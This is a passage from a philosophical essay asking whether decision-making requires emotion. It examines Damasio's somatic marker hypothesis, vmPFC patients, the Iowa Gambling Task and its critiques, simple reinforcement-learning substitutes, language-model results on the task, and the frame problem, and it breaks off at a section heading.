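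In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) describes how this might work. When a kind of situation has repeatedly occurred with a certain emotion, the vmPFC stores the link. If a similar situation comes up, the vmPFC reactivates the emotion through other structures, such as the amygdala. In the "body loop", the heart, gut and muscles change, and the brain regions that map the body register the change. In the "as-if body loop", signals go straight to those regions, which take on the pattern that a bodily change would have produced. Either way, the pattern accompanies the thought of an outcome and marks that outcome as good or bad. The person may notice a feeling, or the marker may bias the choice without their knowing.

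The as-if loop is quicker than waiting for the body, and Damasio suspects that adults may use it more often. The loop also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone whose heart rate and skin show no reaction may still have used a marker. Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence and called the hypothesis elegant, but said it needed more empirical support and a clearer formulation.

Part of the unclarity is that markers could help with a decision in several ways. Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, reports an analysis by Linquist and Bartol (2012), who separated five stages at which markers might act:

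1. Recognising that a decision is needed. A marker alerts the agent.
2. Generating options. Markers boost attention and working memory so that options come to mind.
3. Deliberating. Markers may pick out which considerations are relevant, or they may limit the time and energy that the agent spends.
4. Valuing and ranking. The marker on each option counts for or against it, and the option with the best total wins.
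5. Acting. Markers supply the drive to carry out the choice.

The stages need not occur in this order, and a person might need markers at one stage but not at another. The patient with the two dates knew he had a decision to make and had plenty of considerations to weigh. When somebody named a date, he accepted it immediately. His trouble therefore seems to have been in limiting his deliberation or in ranking the dates.

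The more familiar explanation is that markers rank the options. Damasio writes that without markers, options become "virtually equalized", leaving the person only slow logical operations for choosing between them. This is plausible for a risky investment, which a healthy person's unease would mark as bad, but less so for two dates that really are almost equal. If markers reflect how good each date is, the two markers will be almost equal too, and comparing them will give a healthy person little help.

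A healthy person senses that the comparison isn't worth making, and Damasio's own account of the episode is largely about this. In his account, most people would have pictured the wasted time and felt bad about it, and pictured the researchers watching them and felt embarrassed. They would then have followed a gut feeling, done the equivalent of tossing a coin, or told the researcher to choose. The useful emotion, on this account, is about the deliberation rather than the dates. Tossing a coin or letting the researcher choose requires no feeling about either date.

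### Emotion as a value function

Sutskever described a similar case while discussing AI in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotional processing through "a stroke or an accident". The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. He resembles Elliot, although Elliot had a tumour and still became angry now and then. Sutskever was speaking from memory and may have combined several patients or been thinking of someone other than Elliot.

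He took the case to suggest that emotions help make a person a viable agent. When Patel asked what the equivalent in machine learning would be, Sutskever answered that it should be some kind of value function. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a given situation. In its standard form:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

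Here s is the situation, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the next three steps. E is the average over possible outcomes if the agent keeps following its current strategy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is a guaranteed 10 at the third step, the situation is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

Sutskever's example was chess. The result comes only at the end of the game, but a player who loses a piece knows straight away that something has gone wrong. A program with a good value function can likewise learn from the loss of the piece without finishing the game. The benefit grows with the length of the task. Suppose a program spends a thousand steps on one approach to a mathematical problem and then finds it unpromising. A value function lets it learn immediately not to take that approach in similar cases, rather than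 only after it has produced a complete solution and received a grade.

Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that people may need them to be effective. In his view, emotions can be so useful because they are simple. Complex mechanisms can be very good at particular jobs, but simple ones tend to work across a wide range of situations, including modern ones our ancestors never met.

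This may be a good account of what emotions do for people, but it doesn't help show that a machine needs them. The value function in Sutskever's chess example is already software that turns positions into numbers. If emotion matters because it acts as a value function, an engineer can supply that function directly. Sutskever did doubt whether today's training gives AI systems everything that emotion gives people, though he thought it could.

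Later in the interview, he said that anything an AI developer can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly". He was talking about training, not patients. But if emotion is a kind of value function, the remark implies that an agent could manage without emotion, given enough time. A believer can fairly reply that "more slowly" might mean a thousand times more slowly, which would be a severe handicap. The sceptic's better answer is that a machine can keep the value function and its speed without having the emotion.

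However, a value function does not determine when an agent should stop thinking. If it immediately gave the exact value of each date, the agent would take the date with the higher value. The patient struggled because he kept looking for further considerations, each of which might have changed the estimate slightly.

### When further thought is not worth its cost

Suppose that one date is worth 10.0 to the patient and the other 10.2, that he doesn't know which is better, and that each minute of thought takes away 0.05 in the same units. Half an hour of thought can gain him at most 0.2, but it takes away 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, so even if he picks the better date, he is left with 10.2 − 1.5 = 8.7. Taking the worse date at once would have given him 10.0, and tossing a coin would have given him 10.1 on average. Even if he could be certain of finding the better date, he would have to do it in less than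 two minutes to beat the coin.

An agent can avoid the half-hour by deliberating only while the expected improvement in the choice is greater than what it loses by thinking longer. Suppose the patient is leaning towards the first date, and there is a one-in-ten chance that another minute with his appointment book would give him a reason to switch, for a gain of 0.2. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 he loses by spending the minute, so he should stop.

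The same rule allows more thought when the stakes are higher, which a fixed two-minute limit would not. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the first date clashes with a medical operation, and missing the operation would be a loss of 20, a minute spent checking is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and he should check.

Under this rule, an agent that looks only one minute ahead will stop too early when one minute of thought is useless but ten would settle the question, so it should also consider longer periods. A more serious problem is that estimating the value of further thought takes thought too. If the agent had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, it might never get to the choice itself. It needs an estimate that takes almost no computation, which it can get from experience. After a few hundred appointments, a scheduling program could have a record of how often an extra minute changed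 its choice and how much the change was worth. It could look up the average and think longer only when something unusual, such as the word "surgery", appears in the calendar.

Like a somatic marker, this record provides a quick evaluation, learned from past outcomes, that cuts deliberation short, so someone who thinks emotions are necessary may object that it is one. The similarity may explain why markers are useful to people. But in Damasio's theory a marker is a signal from the body or the brain's simulation of such a signal, and the scheduling program has no body to represent. Looking up an average, like setting a timer, is also not an emotion in Goldenberg and Gross's sense.

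The appointment story suggests that a substitute for emotion would work in people. The patient stopped deliberating when the researchers told him which date to take, though his emotions had not been restored. This isn't a full test, because the researchers made the choice for him. A better test would give such patients many pairs of near-equal dates, charge them for each minute, and tell half the patients to toss a coin when a two-minute timer rings. If the patients with the timer did as well as healthy people, they would have overcome the difficulty without recovering the emotion.

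### What the damage took away

Elliot still had emotions, as do other patients with vmPFC damage. He had brief outbursts of anger, then calmed down and held no grudge. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) lists irritability and blunted emotional experience among the typical changes. One study in the review found that patients reported sharp decreases in negative emotion, but a later one found normal responses when researchers induced different moods, and more negative feeling in general. Findings on regret also conflict. Patients in one gambling study felt less regret than healthy people, but those in another felt a normal amount, perhaps because their damage did not extend into the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

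Damasio and his colleague Antoine Bechara have suggested that the vmPFC matters for emotions about what might happen, but not for emotions about what has just happened. Some evidence fits this: Dunn and colleagues report that in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game Damasio's group uses to study decisions, patients' skin still reacted to wins and losses but not in anticipation of a risky choice. So someone who believes that decisions require emotion can still argue that these patients lack the emotions that matter for decisions. That claim is narrower than the popular one that people without emotion cannot decide. These patients provide no evidence for the popular claim, because they have emotions.

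Damage to the vmPFC also impairs abilities that are not obviously emotional. In a simulated search for an apartment, patients took longer than healthy people and found fewer feasible solutions. They have trouble imagining future events, and those they do imagine are closer to the present. Their preferences are also less consistent. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z, but Schneider and Koenigs report that vmPFC damage disrupts this pattern, even for simple things like foods and colours.

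Inconsistency alone might account for the half-hour with the appointment book. If the first date seems better at one moment and the second at the next, a person could go back and forth indefinitely, even with a normal dislike of wasting time. Damasio might answer that markers keep preferences stable, so the emotional loss causes the inconsistency. But in one study patients had trouble telling winning decks of cards from losing ones, yet could still learn which of two hand movements brought more reward. It is hard to see why a general loss of feeling would impair them on one task and not the other. Damasio did not rule out that Elliot had a subtle defect of working memory. On the right side, Elliot's injury also extended well beyond the vmPFC, so even a perfect match between his symptoms and the theory would not show which part of the damage caused them.

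These cases support the distinction between motives and emotions, at least for the emotions that the damage affected. The patient who compared dates wanted to arrive safely, drove accordingly, and apparently wanted a convenient date for his next visit. Elliot started businesses and married again. If blunted emotion had removed their goals, these patients would have been idle rather than stuck on decisions.

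These cases don't show that motivation was entirely normal. Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work. Damasio also cites a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Richard Brickner studied in 1932, after surgeons had removed much of the stockbroker's frontal lobes. The man kept planning his return to work but never carried out even the simplest of his plans. And the goals these patients kept may have depended on the emotions they still had. To find out, we would need a patient with no emotion at all, and no patient in this literature is close to that.

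A failure to stop deliberating also doesn't explain everything these patients do. Elliot agonised over how to sort documents but rushed into a ruinous business, and Damasio considers random and impulsive choices related to the slow ones. The missing-marker theory has an advantage here, because a person without alarm signals might dwell too long on harmless choices and also fail to avoid dangerous ones. A stopping rule would help only with the dwelling, and to avoid the bad investment an agent would also need a reasonable estimate of what it could lose.

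### Applying the four conditions

The task is easy to state without mentioning emotion. An agent chooses one of two dates, and its score is the value of that date minus a penalty for the time taken to choose. Without the penalty, the patient did nothing wrong by taking half an hour. The somatic marker hypothesis also gives "emotion" a fixed meaning that is narrower than having goals, as long as its defenders keep to bodily signals and the brain's simulations of them.

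The evidence does not meet the third condition, that the system fails when only emotion is missing. The patients had lost only some of their emotion, and they had lost other things with it. The appointment story is also a single episode, with no healthy person doing the same task for comparison. Better experiments on people might fix these problems, but they would not help with the fourth condition, because flipping a coin is an easy substitute for emotion when the options really are nearly equal. When the agent does not know how close they are, it can use the stopping rule to decide whether finding out is worth the time.

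The rule works this well because the two dates, the appointment book and the value of a minute are all given in advance. In a less orderly situation, the agent would have to estimate the value of considerations it has not yet thought of, which is part of the frame problem. That problem is a much better place to look for a task that requires emotions.

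## Learning from wins and losses: the Iowa Gambling Task

Patients like Elliot made ruinous decisions at home but passed almost every laboratory test. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game that it hoped they would fail, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. It is the closest thing to a laboratory counterexample, because the score is an amount of money, and healthy people usually improve with practice while patients with vmPFC damage usually don't.

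### The four decks

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the game. Players get a loan of $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, A, B, C and D. They turn over one card at a time, from any deck, and try to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, but nobody tells the players this or how the decks differ.

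Chiu and Lin (2007), in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, list the payoff of every card. These are the first ten cards of each deck:

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250, on the ninth card | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
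| C | $50 | five of $50 | $500 − $250 = +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250, on the tenth card | $500 − $250 = +$250 |

Decks A and B look better because each card pays twice as much, but they lose money in the long run. Deck B is especially misleading. Its first eight cards pay a total of $800 with no penalties, but the ninth carries a penalty larger than that total.

Players have difficulty calculating the exact results during the game. Even healthy people with superior memory and IQ could not give net figures for the decks when Bechara and colleagues asked them to think aloud and keep track of the penalties. The researchers concluded that players have to rely on an estimate of which decks pay in the long run. This seems right, but that estimate does not have to be a feeling.

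### How the patients play

The 1994 study compared 44 healthy people with seven patients who had vmPFC damage, including Elliot. The healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played about as well as the healthy group, even though several had memory problems, so brain damage in general does not explain the result. Elliot did no better when the researchers retested him a month later, a day after that, and six months after that.

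The patients did react to losses. After a large penalty they avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players do, but they returned to it after a few more cards.

In 1996 the Iowa group added a measure of arousal. They passed a small current through the skin, which conducts electricity better when people sweat, to detect arousal that the person may not notice. According to Dunn and colleagues, 12 healthy people began to show a skin response shortly before they chose a card, and the response was larger before cards from decks A and B. Seven patients with frontal damage that included the vmPFC never developed this response. The Iowa group took the anticipatory response to be a sign of a somatic marker.

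A year later, in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) interrupted the game at intervals to ask ten healthy people and six patients what they thought was going on. They reported that the healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, before they could say which were which. About three of the ten healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally, while three of the six patients worked it out and still played badly.

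These results resemble a double dissociation between knowing and choosing. Some healthy people seemed to choose well without knowing which decks were better, while some patients knew but still did not choose well. If both findings hold, knowledge of the decks is neither necessary nor sufficient for good play, and something else must guide it. Damasio's group thinks this is emotion.

### What healthy players know

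The first half has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group had missed much of what players knew because it asked only broad questions, such as how they felt about the game. People often leave out things they are unsure of when answering these. Maia and McClelland repeated the experiment with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original questions. The other rated each deck and estimated how much it paid, how often it charged a penalty and the average size of the penalty.

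Those estimates imply a net result for each deck:

net result per card = gain − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

A player who thinks that deck B pays $100 per card, with a $1,250 loss once every ten cards, has enough information to work out that the deck loses an average of $25 per card, even if they never do the calculation.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. A player who has taken eight cards from deck B, for example, has won $800 and has no reason to avoid it.

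From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students in the second group could identify one of their two best decks. Their answers were more reliable than their choices. Students who chose well could nearly always report something about the payoffs that justified the choice. The group asked the original questions reproduced the Iowa group's significant results, which suggests that the difference came from the questions.

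The experiment removes the main reason for thinking that healthy people choose well before they know why. It does not show that the students chose well because of what they knew, and Maia and McClelland acknowledge that unconscious biases might still have contributed.

In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis had never depended on unconscious knowledge. It says that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. They relied instead on the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They also thought their view was supported by the finding that healthy students knew more than their choices showed, because emotion might affect whether people act on what they know. But a student who takes a card from a deck they think is bad may just be checking it, or taking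 a risk for fun.

The reply also raises a good question. If the anticipatory skin response only results from knowing that a deck is bad, why did the patients who knew this not have it? Maia and McClelland had suggested that the injury might disconnect knowledge from both action and the mechanisms that make people sweat. The missing response and the bad choices would then share a cause, but neither would cause the other. The vmPFC does have separate outputs that could serve these purposes. Some go to centres that control the heart and sweat glands, and others go directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions.

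So it remains unclear why the patients did not act on what they knew. There were only three of them, and the money was not real. If the injury had made them less interested in winning play money, the result would reflect a loss of motive and would be weak evidence about emotion in any narrower sense.

### What the skin responses measure

The sweating before a card from deck A or B may reflect how much is at stake rather than being a warning that the deck is bad. These bad decks are also the most variable, with bigger gains and much bigger penalties. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues tried a version in which the good decks varied most. Maia and McClelland report that players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and they chose those decks more often.

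The Iowa group answered that the response might mark a bad option in the original game and a good one in the modified game. This is possible, since excitement and dread can both make people sweat. But players cannot use a signal to choose between good and bad decks if it is the same for both. They would need another bodily signal that distinguishes the decks, and Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not found one.

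Later studies found that the skin response is only weakly related to performance. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory responses and performance. Differences in the skin response therefore account for about 5% of the differences in performance (0.22 squared). In the eight studies that compared responses before bad and good decks, the effect was only 0.10. The two smallest of these, with 12 participants each, found by far the largest effects, and the pattern of results suggested that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

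A weak correlation still gives the hypothesis some support, particularly because skin conductance is a crude measure of emotion. But the correlation does not show which causes which, since players who understand the decks better may also react more strongly to them. In one study in the review, Fernie and Tunney found that after about 40 cards people knew enough about the decks to choose well, and that they learned to do so without developing an anticipatory response.

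### The order of the cards

Bechara and colleagues first described the patients' problem as insensitivity to the future, meaning that the patients take the $100 now and ignore the penalty later. Maia and McClelland point out that this doesn't fit the game, because any penalty arrives as soon as its card is drawn. A player who cared only about the next card would still do best to take it from deck C or D, provided they had learned what to expect.

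They think that the order of the cards matters more. Decks A and B start well, so a successful player has to form a good impression of them and then drop it. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes have trouble with it even in very simple tasks. In one task, patients earned points by touching one pattern and not another, until the rule switched. They could say that the rule had switched, but they kept responding as before.

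Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing only the order of the cards in each deck, so that A and B no longer had an early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that patients with vmPFC damage then performed about as well as healthy people.

This result is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that the task requires emotion. The patients had the same brain damage and still had to learn from wins and losses, with penalties they could not predict. If they fail the original game because they have no somatic markers, they should have failed this one too.

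Bechara and colleagues answered that reversal learning depends on a somatic marker. In their view, a person about to repeat a choice that used to pay needs an emotional signal to stop. They added that many of these patients do well on the card-sorting test, in which the rule also changes without warning. But that test requires switching from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, which may depend on a different part of the frontal lobes.

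If the Iowa group is right about the stop signal, the task shows that people need emotion to overcome a favourable first impression, but not to learn from experience in general. The stop signal also may not have to be emotional. A chess program that abandons a promising line after finding a refutation has a stop signal of some kind too.

Modelling by Julie Stout and colleagues, which Bechara and colleagues cite, suggests another description of the problem, in which the patients' choices seemed to depend on the latest result and not on the whole history of the game. If a player's impression of a deck fades by a tenth with each further card, then five cards after a net loss of $1,150 on deck B, the impression still stands at about −$679. If it fades by half each time, it is down to about −$36, and a deck that pays $100 may soon look attractive again. This would explain why the patients avoid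 a deck after a penalty and then go back too soon. The two players differ only in how fast they forget, and that difference could have an emotional cause or some other cause.

A low score on the Iowa Gambling Task is not a reliable sign of lost emotion, because patients with damage to the upper and outer part of the frontal lobes, which is important for working memory, also do badly in some studies. The Iowa group accepts this and says that these patients fail for a different reason.

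### Healthy people and deck B

If emotional signals guided healthy people towards the decks that pay in the long run, they should learn to avoid both A and B. Most do avoid A, but *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which 13 of 17 studies found that people chose deck B as often as deck D. Deck B loses $250 every ten cards and deck D gains $250, but both have a penalty on only one card in ten.

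Chiu and Lin suspected that people pay more attention to how often a deck costs them money than to how much. This would also explain why they like deck C. Most of its penalties are $50 or less and come with a $50 gain, so the player usually at least breaks even. Chiu and Lin changed the amounts so that C produced a visible loss on half its cards, as A does, but kept the total for ten cards the same. Forty-eight students played this version twice, for 200 cards in all. They preferred B and D to A and C, and whether a deck made money overall had no significant effect on their choices.

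These students presumably had normal emotions, yet they chose a losing deck. Their emotions may even have contributed to the choice, since eight or nine wins in a row feel good. People who do well on the original task may therefore succeed partly because its payoffs happen to suit a preference for infrequent losses.

### Players with little feedback from the body

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to study people whose brains get less information from their bodies. In 2001 North and O'Carroll tested people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck, who played about as well as uninjured people. In 2004 Heims and colleagues tested patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating, blood pressure and other automatic reactions. These patients have trouble producing the bodily changes that accompany emotion, but they played at least as well as healthy people.

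If the task required signals from the body, people with weaker signals should do worse, whatever the cause, but here they did not. The test is imperfect because the vagus nerve runs outside the spinal cord and still carries signals from the heart and gut after a neck injury. This objection is weaker for the patients with autonomic failure, because their bodies produce much less of a reaction in the first place.

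Damasio could answer that these people relied on the as-if loop, since an adult who loses bodily feedback may have decades of experience from which to simulate it. This defence is coherent, but it weakens the Iowa group's own evidence. If markers can work without a bodily response, the missing skin response in patients with vmPFC damage doesn't show that they have no markers.

Researchers can still test the as-if loop, because damage to the regions that represent the body, such as the insula and the somatosensory cortex, should disrupt the simulation and lead to bad choices. Latibeaudiere and colleagues also describe patients with damage to the amygdala, who play badly and show no skin response even after they win or lose. This is better evidence for the Iowa group, because it comes from a different injury that also blunts emotional reactions. But it has the usual weakness of evidence from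 brain damage, because the amygdala may also help people learn the value of things without emotion.

### A learner that keeps averages

Whatever these experiments show about people, a machine can play the game without anything like a somatic marker. It needs to remember two numbers for each deck: how many cards it has taken and the average result. After each card it updates the average:

new average = old average + (latest result − old average) ÷ number of cards taken from that deck

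After eight cards from deck B, the learner's average for the deck is $100. The ninth card pays $100 and costs $1,250, a result of −$1,150. This one card changes the deck's rating from very good to bad, because the new average is 100 + (−1,150 − 100) ÷ 9, or about −$39.

Suppose the learner tries each deck once and then always takes the deck with the highest average. It starts with A and B, which both average $100. The third card from A lowers that deck's average to $50, and the ninth card from B lowers that deck's average to −$39. The learner then takes two more cards from A, which lower that deck's average to $10. However it breaks ties, it takes only five cards from A and nine from B, all within the first 27 cards of the game. After that it stays with C and D, whose averages never fall below $20 in the published list of payoffs.

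This learner has a weakness, which is that it can give up on a good deck after one unlucky card. If deck D's penalty of $250 came first, its average would start at −$200, and the learner would never try it again. That would not matter here, because deck C is equally good, but it could matter in another game. One remedy is to take a random deck now and then, for instance on one card in twenty. This strategy is called epsilon-greedy. Another is to give each deck a bonus for being unfamiliar and to choose the highest total:

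score of a deck = average result + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of cards taken so far in the game, n is the number taken from this deck, and c controls how much the learner explores. The bonus for a deck tried once is about four and a half times the bonus for a deck tried 20 times. This is a version of the upper confidence bound strategy. The bonus is calculated with a square root and a logarithm, though a person might compare it to curiosity.

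The four averages serve some of the functions of somatic markers, but they are no more emotional than the scheduling program's record of past appointments or a spreadsheet containing the same averages.

The learner also shows what may have gone wrong with the patients who knew which decks were bad. Its knowledge is a list of averages, and its rule for acting is to choose the deck with the highest one. The program runs this rule without needing any motivation. In people, something has to connect what they know to what they do, and emotion may well be part of that connection, but a designer can build the connection directly into a program.

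### Language models on the task

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 360 people with five language models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) on three decision tasks. One was an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task, which 120 of the people played. Because the models' training data probably included descriptions of the original game, the researchers replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs.

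All five models did better than the people. In the last ten rounds, people chose one of the two good decks 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models more than 95%. Those four models' overall scores came close to those of the epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bound strategies.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the people. Before each choice, the models received a complete list of their earlier choices and results, whereas the people saw only their latest result and running total and had to remember the rest. This could explain much of the models' advantage. It doesn't matter for whether the task needs emotion, though, because a written record might replace emotion. Researchers could give patients with vmPFC damage the same list. If the patients still chose badly, poor memory for past results could not be the explanation.

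Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration*, had a much larger human sample of 1,763 Chinese students. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview, gave the decks random three-letter names, and ran each model 48 times with instructions to reason step by step and 48 times without. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students did on average, and about as much as the best 48 students. However, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview failed at the game without step-by-step reasoning. They repeated the same choices and did not adapt, so the researchers left those runs out.

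Zhang and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the choices and found that the language models were more consistent than the students, but the students made better use of results from further back in the game. The researchers suggest that this advantage may come from emotional systems such as somatic markers, which they think language models lack. They did not measure emotion in either group, so this is a guess. The advantage also did not give the students higher scores.

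These results refute the claim that the task needs emotion only if the models have no emotions, and language models may have states that function like emotions. The learner with the running averages is therefore the better example for the sceptic because, although it is far less capable, we know what is inside it.

### Whether the task is a counterexample

The task easily meets the first condition because an examiner can score it by counting money. It meets the second as long as the Iowa group keeps to Damasio's definition of a marker. It may no longer do so when the group says that any signal to abandon a losing choice is emotional, because the task would then require emotion by definition.

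The evidence does not meet the third condition, that people fail when they lose emotion and nothing else. The patients with vmPFC damage have also lost some of their ability to reverse what they have learned, and they do well when the cards are in a different order. People who have lost much of their bodily feedback do well even with the original order. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that people need a brain region involved in emotion to give up a choice that used to pay, but it does not show that they need the emotion itself.

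The fourth condition decides the question, because eight numbers and a little arithmetic can replace whatever emotion does in this game. Any computer can do this easily, using fewer resources than a human brain needs to run.

Someone who thinks emotions are necessary could reply that the game is much simpler than ordinary life. The learner gets every result in dollars, but people have to compare money with embarrassment, pain and the loss of a friend. They also rarely get to try the same option nine times. Elliot, who lost his savings to a business partner, could not have averaged the results of many earlier deals with that partner. To make a better decision, he would have had to work out which of his experiences with other people and other deals were relevant, and judge the partner from those.

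## Finding what is relevant

The patient with the appointment book had only two dates to compare, but Elliot, choosing a business partner, had to work out which of the thousands of things he knew about people and money were relevant to this one man. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and several have proposed that emotion solves it. Finding what is relevant is therefore a promising candidate for a task that requires emotion, and a general intelligence has to do it in almost everything it does.

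### From logic to relevance

The name "frame problem" comes from a technical difficulty in early AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number and telephones somebody. They could not prove that the call would succeed until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

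A robot making tea has the same trouble. Suppose its designer gives it two rules: after it fills a cup, the cup is full, and after it carries a cup to the table, the cup is on the table. The robot fills a cup and carries it over. Anyone would conclude that a full cup is now on the table, but this does not follow from the rules, which leave open that carrying a cup empties it. The designer can add a statement that carrying a cup does not change how full it is. But almost every pairing of an action with a property needs a statement like this, known as a frame axiom. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of them.

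The obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this assumption, because new information never cancels an earlier conclusion. For example, learning that a cup has a hole in it should cancel the conclusion that the cup is still full. Researchers therefore developed logics in which a system can withdraw conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

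Philosophers saw a wider problem behind it. When the robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon that was lying in it, but the teapot hasn't. If the robot had anything like human knowledge, checking every belief would take an enormous amount of work each time it moved an arm. It should check only the relevant beliefs, and which ones are relevant depends on what it is doing. It needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but the newly exposed shelf matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard.

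Fast lookup doesn't remove the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it can't help us work out that we need to know about bananas and mandolins. De Sousa, whose proposal Seager develops, described this as a paradox, because we have to ignore most of what we could infer, but we seem to need to examine everything to know what we may ignore.

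### Knowing the situation and recognising it

Ransom clarifies the debate with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Michael Wheeler. Sometimes an agent knows what situation it is in and has to find what matters there. A robot that knows it is making tea for a guest should ask whether the guest takes milk and ignore the colour of the teapot. At other times the agent has to recognise which situation it is in. Whether it matters to a person that her fridge has no milk depends on whether she is at the supermarket, has any money, and is about to go on holiday. If an earthquake starts while she is shopping, the milk stops mattering. Ransom compares an agent in this position to a student who has memorised many formulas and must recognise which of them, if any, applies to a real problem.

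Recognising the situation looks like the harder task, because there is no complete list of situations to choose from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that trying to recognise a situation leads to a regress. An agent has to pick out the situation's relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on some broader situation, which the agent also has to recognise. Ransom allows that the regress may end, but reaching that end could still take far too long.

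The regress is a problem for a system that identifies situations by applying one explicit rule after another. It is less clearly a problem for a system that responds to many features at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals for such a system, and neither relies on emotion. In Wheeler's proposal, the parts of the system continually affect one another's contributions. In Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's proposal, many specialised processes work in parallel, each handling relevance in its own area, and a shared "global workspace" combines the results.

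### What emotion might contribute

De Sousa wrote in 1987 that "No logic determines salience", meaning that reasoning cannot tell us what to notice. He thought emotion does this by making some things stand out and keeping others out of mind, and he compared it to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. What the person knows does not affect the visual system, a feature that philosophers call information encapsulation. This makes vision fast, and de Sousa thought that an emotion temporarily narrows reasoning in a similar way.

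In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Majeed finds three possible reasons in de Sousa's account why reasoning couldn't find what is relevant by itself. A person has too many stored facts to check one by one, often has too little time, and can draw a potentially infinite number of inferences from the facts. If so, decisions would be impossible in practice without emotion. In *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?*, Majeed points out that Damasio's claim is more modest, because the decisions Damasio discusses would merely take too long without emotion.

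Dylan Evans's "search hypothesis" is about when to stop listing the consequences of an action. If the tea robot considers five actions, each action has five possible consequences, and each consequence has five more, it has 125 outcomes to consider at the third level and nearly ten million at the tenth. It needs a way to choose which branch to explore first and a test for when an outcome is good enough to stop searching. Evans thinks that emotions provide both. Ransom objects that Evans never explains how emotions determine which branch comes first. One possible rule is to start with the option that arouses the strongest feeling, but this works only if the option arouses a feeling before the agent has considered its consequences, perhaps because the agent has tried it before.

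The psychologists Timothy Ketelaar and Peter Todd hold that emotions help a limited mind get around the frame problem by determining what it attends to in the first place. Ransom finds this claim too ambitious. Jason Megill and Jon Cogburn give emotions "a prominent role" in protecting humans from the problem, which leaves room for other mechanisms. In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard argued that AI had ignored the part that feelings and intuition play in human problem solving, and that engineers could give computers something similar. She was recommending a promising design, and other designs might work too.

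In the same year, Steven Pinker wrote that most AI researchers thought freely behaving robots would need something like emotions just to know what to do next. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, quotes this and argues that whatever filter engineers built would be "affect in name only", because human emotions are inseparable from hormones, courtship and child-rearing. Moss expected a robot with such a filter to be overwhelmed by a playground full of running children, which a teacher manages routinely. But if Moss is right that the filter would not be emotion, it is a substitute for emotion wherever it does work.

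### Ransom's objection

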